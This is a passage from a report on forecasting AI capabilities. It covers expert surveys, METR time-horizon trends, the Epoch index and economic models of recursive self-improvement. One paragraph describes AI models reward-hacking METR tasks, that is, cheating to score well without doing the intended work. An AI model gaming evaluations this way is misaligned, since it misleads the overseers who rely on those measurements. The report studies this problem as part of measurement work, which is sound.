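*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others about the full automation of labour, meaning all occupations. The first group gave even odds by 2047, and the second by 2116, 69 years later. Researchers ought to give much the same date for both, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

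According to the definitions quoted in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, both groups were asked when unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anybody uses them. Anyone in the second group who read the question correctly would therefore not have allowed for employers who are slow to buy machines, or for laws that forbid them.

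The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations has lasted through several survey rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, gives 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the questions were meant to be logically equivalent. In December 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not say why the difference was so large. Perhaps, though this is a guess, "all occupations" makes people think of surgeons and priests, whom they find hard to imagine replacing, while "every task" makes them think of desk work.

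Whatever the cause, changing the question's wording moves the date by decades, while a new round of the survey has usually moved it by a few years. Anyone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 is giving a date that depends heavily on which wording they chose.

Critics have made a similar complaint about researchers' answers about catastrophe, which bears on premise 4. In December 2024 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question in an earlier round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, but all four mentioned extinction or a similar outcome. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also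 describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer.

The two results are compatible, because a person can give catastrophe a one-in-ten chance and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. The AI Impacts figure supports the claim that many researchers, when asked, will not call the risk negligible, but it doesn't show that the risk is one of their main concerns.

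### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and specialists in AI policy. It also has about 60 "superforecasters", who earned the name by predicting geopolitical events unusually well, and a sample of the American public.

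The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a human professional. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

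The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition newspapers could easily drop by reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050". Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%). By the same arithmetic, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% at about 2058, if one draws a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Combining medians in this way is only approximate.

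The Institute's well-known 23% figure for 2030 is easy to misuse. In 2025 the Institute described three scenarios for the end of the decade. It initially presented its experts as giving a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI beats any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the question, which asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

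A share of panellists is different from a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid", whatever happened, would answer 23% while giving no chance to a majority picking it. Someone who saw a 23% chance of the whole panel picking it would give the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics explained the problem, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also objected that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so panellists who expected much less had no option that matched their view.

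Forecasts depend as much on who is surveyed as on how the question is worded. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey, and their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. That is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median from the same spring. Different definitions account for some of the gap, but people who expect AGI that soon are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

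### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. It has two long-running questions about AGI. The one on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass several tests. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include solving the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question, on the "first general AI system", adds a long adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car.

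On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 23 August 2028 for the weaker milestone (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the harder one (about 1,900). Both dates fall within the loose business timescale, and the first also falls within the strict one. These medians date from before the technology sell-off of 5 November and before Lifland and colleagues moved their own forecast to 2027, so they don't measure forecasters' views in December.

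Neither milestone closely matches superintelligence. A system could explore every room of a 1984 video game and still be unable to do chemistry. A superintelligence without a robot body could not build the model car, so the harder question could resolve after superintelligence arrives, which is the event policymakers care about.

The crowd's date has also moved a lot. The Decoder reported a forecast of January 2026 for the weaker milestone, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. New models explain some of the change, and new forecasters might too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) points out that a crowd's forecast can change without any individual changing their mind, because different people are forecasting.

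### The chance of an early arrival

A median year does not show how likely the event is well before then. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task. Interpolating linearly between those points gives 16% by 2030 and 28% by 2036, the end of the loose business timescale. For the automation of all occupations, the chance does not reach 10% until 2037. The medians for the two wordings are 69 years apart, but the implied chances by 2036 are a little under 10% and about 28%. A government guided by the later median would do nothing for decades about a risk that the same respondents put at almost one in ten by 2036.

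Taking the median across people loses information too. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is nearly 15%. Which one a government should use depends on whether the two worried experts know something the others don't or are overestimating the chance, and we can't tell that from the forecasts alone. The choice matters in practice because experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement among experts made up about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

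Few surveys give a probability for 2030. One exception is a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which asked forecasters when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Chance of early arrival | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030 | Between 2050 and 2100 |
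| Five AI specialists, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% by 2030 | Soon after 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task | 10% by 2027, about 16% by 2030 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every occupation | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 | About 2058 |

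The 16% and all the LEAP figures in the table come from the rough calculations above. None of the rows is about superintelligence, so a reader who thinks the last step to superintelligence would be slow has reason to lower the figures.

LEAP also asked panellists about AI's impact without using the word AGI. They gave probabilities for its impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which classes electricity as a technology of the century, agriculture as one of the millennium, and the rise of humans as one of the epoch. In spring 2026, experts thought electricity the most likely comparison. On average, they gave a 24% chance to the agricultural level and 11% to the highest, while superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. The year 2040 is four years past the loose business timescale, but a roughly one-in-ten chance of something comparable to the rise of humans is not negligible.

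### How well the forecasts have done

The oldest poll has been the most accurate. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London, and most expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more. They were right, whereas Good then expected it by the end of the century.

On narrower questions, recent forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which it scored in 2025, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI later reached on three standard benchmarks. The specialists did less badly than the superforecasters each time, which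 suggests that knowing the field helped more than general forecasting skill.

The LEAP panel then nearly repeated the mistake. In spring 2026 it forecast the longest time horizon any AI would reach on software tasks, at 80% reliability, by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise experts had expected over eight months came in under three weeks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which discusses an earlier round, the Institute itself concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

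The dates forecast for some of the AI Impacts milestones also look too late. In 2023 researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further. The commercial AI that Conitzer tested in 2026 trained a small language model from scratch. One milestone reached early is weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong, since even odds by 2028 are consistent with a good chance of reaching it by 2026.

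The Metaculus crowd, by contrast, was too early. It forecast weakly general AI for January 2026, but the question was still open in July. The miss may reflect the question's rules more than the state of AI, because someone has to run a single system through all the required tests, and companies have little reason to bother with an old video game. Still, it is a reason not to simply make every expert date earlier. Benchmarks are made of problems that are already written down, with answers that a computer can check, and AI companies train hard on that kind of problem. Experts could expect benchmark results too late and still be right that it will be much longer before AI can run a company or a research programme.

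Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most, because most of them put AGI in the 2030s or later. By the time they resolve, it will be too late to use the results.

### What respondents cannot know

Academics who answer surveys about AI may be judging older systems, because outsiders base their views on released models and companies test new ones internally for weeks or months before release. Researchers at the leading companies see the new systems, but the AI Impacts survey probably reaches too few of them. It finds respondents through papers at six academic venues, where the companies publish less and less.

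Asking only company staff would not fix this, because the companies attract optimists, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also told Barfield. That should leave universities with more than their share of doubters, so neither group is neutral.

Low response rates add another uncertainty. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. It reports that nearly everyone who began the 2023 survey finished it, so people quitting partway probably didn't skew those results much, but differences between those who started and those who didn't still could have. Researchers with strong feelings about AI's future, in either direction, may have been more willing to take part.

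Survey results also go out of date quickly. The December 2024 results came out 21 months later, in September 2026, so respondents had answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. The 2042 figure, the newest in the AI Impacts series, therefore reflects what researchers thought before most of the systems now in use existed. LEAP is faster because the Institute surveys its panel every few weeks, but in spring 2026 the facts changed within three weeks, while people were still answering.

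## Extending measured trends in AI capability

The result that passed the LEAP panel's forecast in May 2026 came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR has measured AI models released since 2019 on a single scale, and many forecasts of superintelligence begin by extending its trend line.

Most benchmarks can't be used to extend trends in AI capability. Within a few years models answer nearly every question correctly, and researchers write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using the time people take to complete a task as a common scale. Their main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

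### How METR builds a time horizon

METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. The shortest are single steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest take more than a working day. METR times people with relevant expertise as they do the tasks, and estimates the time for any that nobody has done. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.

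Models nearly always complete the shortest tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, s is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

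The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates of the model's 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon, 27 minutes. Those two points imply that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third (a logistic slope of about 0.4).

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long the AI spends working. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time, or fail at it quickly.

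### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

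Most of these figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version of the test, which METR (2026) expanded from 170 tasks to 228. The figures for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Mythos reached the top of the range that the tasks can measure. METR cautions that measurements at that level are noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

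The estimated doubling time of the time horizon depends on the starting date. METR gets about seven months since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used, and METR's old collection gave 109 days for models since 2024. A common middle figure is four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

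A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent growth more impressive, because models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon doubled about every six months, and were on the harder stretch from o1 to Opus 4.6, when it doubled about every three and a half months.

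On 20 November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

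### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A trend measured on one organisation's software tasks could be specific to those tasks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index combines 37 benchmarks.

Epoch's companion index for mathematics, which it puts on the same scale, shows how such a score can work. A statistical procedure estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones, by finding the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided enough other models took both. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

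GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index in September 2026, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-5 scored 16 points lower 13 months earlier, so the gain was about 15 points a year. Progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. Progress on Anthropic's in-house version, the AECI, has sped up again since October 2025, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the AECI covers only Anthropic's models.

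Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more formally. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. For the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate.

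A fourth measure, built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch points out that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. The index is broader than METR's tasks, but not broad enough to rule out that AI progress is accelerating mainly on work that a computer can check.

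### Extending the line from March 2026

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. A 16-hour horizon must double 3.4 times to reach a month (16 × 2^3.4 ≈ 167) and 7.0 times to reach a year. The table below also starts from Mythos's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which must double 5.8 times to reach a month and 9.3 times to reach a year.

| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One year at 50% | One month at 80% | One year at 80% |
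|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) | 27 months (June 2028) |
| Four months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 23 months (February 2028) | 37 months (April 2029) |
| 207 days, close to the seven-month trend | 23 months (February 2028) | 47 months (February 2030) | 39 months (June 2029) | 64 months (July 2031) |

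Most of these dates fall within the strict reading of the business timescale, and all fall within the loose one. The dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours, every date moves back by one doubling time, or three to seven months.

The trend could also accelerate. Todd describes a common argument that an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months, so later doublings would come faster. A reader replied that junior programmers who can finish a multi-week task can't necessarily lead a project that takes years. This seems right about people, but AI models may not learn these skills in the same order.

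An AI with a year-long horizon would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a year. It would still not be a superintelligence, because many skilled people can do such tasks, and a superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best of them in law, biology and negotiation as well as in software. A company could run thousands of copies at once and get more done than any single employee could, but running more copies of a competent programmer would not produce the ability of a great mathematician.

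Such a system might take over much of the coding at an AI company. The extrapolation is therefore most relevant to predicting an automated coder, though nobody knows what time horizon is enough for that. Predicting superintelligence requires a further argument about how much an automated coder would speed up research.

### How firm the top of the scale is

The extrapolation starts from the least certain point on METR's chart. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month.

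METR's estimates of task length are also least certain for the long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed runs of only 5. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human testers were a small and biased sample of METR's peers. If the testers were too slow by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would still be right. Errors confined to the long tasks are more serious because they change the slope at the recent end of the trend line.

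A model's measured time horizon also depends on how testers treat cheating. In January METR removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", which means scoring well without doing the intended work. Testers still have to decide whether a run in which the model cheats counts as a success. On the curve for Opus 4.5, if 10% of its successes at every task length were cheats, counting them as failures would shorten its horizon by about 30%. If 30% were cheats, the horizon would fall from nearly five hours to one hour. These shares are hypothetical, but they suggest that two careful testers could publish very different horizons for the same model.

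Extending the scale to longer tasks will get harder. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Joel Becker of METR, if horizons keep doubling, there may not be time between evaluations to build and validate tasks that are long enough. A test made of year-long tasks would take at least a year to time properly, so nobody is likely to observe a year-long horizon directly on the day an AI reaches it.

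### Fifty per cent is a low bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the Mythos result is for 50% success, and that an employee who failed at half of their assignments would not last long. He adds that there were no figures for 95% or 99% success and no evidence that Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

For Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's formula implies a 95% horizon of about 2 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. These rough estimates are probably too low, since a few broken tasks or careless slips on short tasks would pull both down. Still, an AI with a long 50% horizon can be too unreliable to work unsupervised for ten minutes on anything that has to be right.

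How much a model's failures matter depends on how easily its results can be checked. If a program can test a result in seconds, a model that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts on average, and may still be far cheaper than a person. Much of AI research, though not all, can be checked this way. Failures matter more in surgery or central banking, where there is only one attempt.

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the dates in the table by about two and a half doublings, if the two horizons grow at the same rate. They did for years, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon had recently been growing more slowly. Before METR published its figures for Mythos, Todd wrote that the model's 80% horizon should be around 6 hours, which would amount to six months of progress in two months, and called it a key figure to watch. METR's figure was about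 3 hours. That is double the previous record of 1.5 hours, so it supports the existing trend much better than it supports a new acceleration.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. None involves working with another person or AI agent, and few penalize a mistake. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", and they averaged 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to a passage Second Thoughts quotes in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

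METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Todd infers from this that performance on messy work will follow the same trend, but later. That is reasonable for moderately messy tasks, but the finding is little evidence about tasks with messiness scores from 9 to 16, because METR had none.

Until September 2026, the argument could go little further than this because data on real work was lacking. Then OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) showed how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. An AI classifier judged the outcomes. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

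The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), used these figures to argue that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. He calculates that agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by a factor of more than 100.

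Forecasters had expected part of this. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and METR estimated that someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. As Naam acknowledges, *AI 2027* had also said the gap between benchmark times and real ones could be large. Adjusting for a tenfold difference in programmers' speed would reduce his factor of 33 to about 3.

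A constant gap of any size only delays the forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would do more damage to the forecast. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If the gap is widening, the time horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the measured trend, and the dates in the table above do not apply to it.

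OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those two points, with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

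| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | A working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | Mid-2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | Early 2041 |

Naam and the forecasters he criticises could therefore both be right about the same agents. The horizon for real research work seems to be growing nearly as fast as METR's at a 50% success rate, but it has barely grown at 80%. The 80% estimate in the second row is less reliable, because it extends a curve drawn through two points to tasks ten times shorter than either. The lack of growth may also be partly due to the requests themselves. If one in six is too vague for anybody to carry out, no improvement in the model will raise the success rate much above 83%.

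OpenAI warns that researchers may also delegate different work as the models improve, which could raise or lower the success rates. The rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In the earlier data, from the six months to July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

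*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a small test in which Epoch gave six models tasks from its everyday work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, though two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model. A high ECI score therefore doesn't yet mean that a model can replace a research assistant.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust the early dates in the extrapolation and to stop treating METR's hours as hours of office work. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence is decades away. That conclusion holds only if the 80% reliability line stays as flat as it looked over a few months of 2026, and if speeding up research depends on high reliability.

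### Limits on money, chips and people

Any extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Developers have been increasing the computing power they use by three to four times a year, according to research that *METR Time Horizons* cites, and they have been hiring researchers quickly. They can't keep up either pace for very long.

Capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta is set to rise by 77% in 2026, to $725 billion. Four more years at that rate would take it to about $7 trillion in 2030, around a fifth of annual US GDP. Even a very profitable industry would struggle to raise that much. Companies can increase computing power for training faster than total spending for a while by giving training a larger share of their chips, but only until training uses all of them.

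Staffing has a similar limit. If Anthropic doubled its 5,300 employees every year, it would have about 85,000 by late 2030, and its rivals would be trying to hire the same people. Universities take five years or more to train a researcher and can't double their intake annually.

So the inputs will probably grow much more slowly after about 2030. Progress should then slow too, unless AI systems are by then good enough to speed up research. On this view, the chance of reaching superintelligence in any given year is highest over the next several years and then drops, unlike the smooth curve that a median date of 2047 suggests. A government that had not seen superintelligence by 2033 could therefore reasonably conclude that the danger had receded for some time.

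The slowdown could come sooner. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. Reinforcement learning initially used a tiny share of developers' computing power, so they could multiply that share many times without buying many more chips. They can no longer do this once it takes up a sizeable share, so the post forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no sign of this slowdown by September 2026.

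But the same history weakens the case for a firm limit in 2030. Reinforcement learning let developers advance about two years further than the old trend while their computing power grew no faster than before. Another discovery like it would again let them advance further with the same computing power, but no one can plan when it will come. AI systems that do research could make up for the shortage of staff but not the shortage of chips. If experiments need chips more than they need people, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

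## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

The shortest forecasts of superintelligence assume much faster progress than measured trends would give. *AI 2027* predicted that full automation of coding would lead, within one year, to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" (quoted in Reed 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). At the recent pace, a year brings about as much progress as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A forecast like this therefore depends on recursive self-improvement making research much faster than it was when people did it.

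*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock, as long as there are chips to run them. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines improving machines. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the feedback from AI improving AI may be too weak to make up for that, as nine economists point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

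People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from ordinary feedback to AI that builds its successors entirely by itself, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) treats as the full version. Because the term is so broad, Cunningham and colleagues ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more staff or chips.

### The growth law

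Most of these models use an equation that economists developed to study innovation. Let S be the quality of AI software, so that doubling S gets twice as much out of the same chips, and let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent a measures how much faster S grows when research effort increases. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make S grow twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as S grows. If b is 1, doubling S halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

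While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a − b), so as S increases, the growth rate rises if a is greater than b and falls if b is greater than a.

Take a = 1 and b = 0.8. Each doubling of S takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, converges to about 7.7 times the length of the first. With b = 1.43, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, and the process slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, the times are:

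| Total improvement in S | b = 0.8 | b = 1 (steady growth) | b = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 27 years |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 3.6 years | 10 years | Over 500 years |
| Infinite | 3.9 years | Never | Never |

The infinity in the last row is an artefact of the equation. No software can get infinite work out of a fixed number of chips, so the model breaks down sometime before 3.9 years. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already runs at 50% of a chip's potential and so can become at most twice as efficient.

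In a 2025 Forethought paper on how quick and big such an explosion would be, Davidson and Houlden therefore added a limit on how good software can get. They guessed that the explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

They also allowed for a sudden speed-up when automated researchers first start work, which matters even if b is greater than a. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster overnight, so that the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. With b = 1.43, progress then slows, returning to its old speed after 17 months. By then S has doubled eight times, which would have taken four years at the old speed. Conitzer suggests that if the process fizzles out, we might be left with somewhat better AI of much the same kind, but in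 this example software would still improve 256-fold. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence, so showing that b exceeds a would not rule out a dangerous few years.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can't easily measure a and b separately, but they can estimate the ratio a/b from periods in which software and research effort both grew steadily. For S to grow at a constant rate, R^a must grow at the same rate as S^b, so a/b equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R.

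In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. He bases the efficiency estimate mainly on the fall in the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates based on training.

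Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Two are from Forethought, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published another two with Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. The last column below is calculated from the central estimates, assuming a = 1.

| Source | Data | Estimate of a/b | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
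|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 | 0.59 to 1 |

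Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. The size of the ratio matters almost as much as whether it is above one. If the first doubling takes six months, the model reaches infinity in less than two years with a ratio of 1.89, but takes more than eleven years with a ratio of 1.07, which is beyond even the loose business timescale.

The estimates also assume that more researchers can always make up for worse ones. Tadepalli objects that, under the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the single measure of research effort with two measures. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

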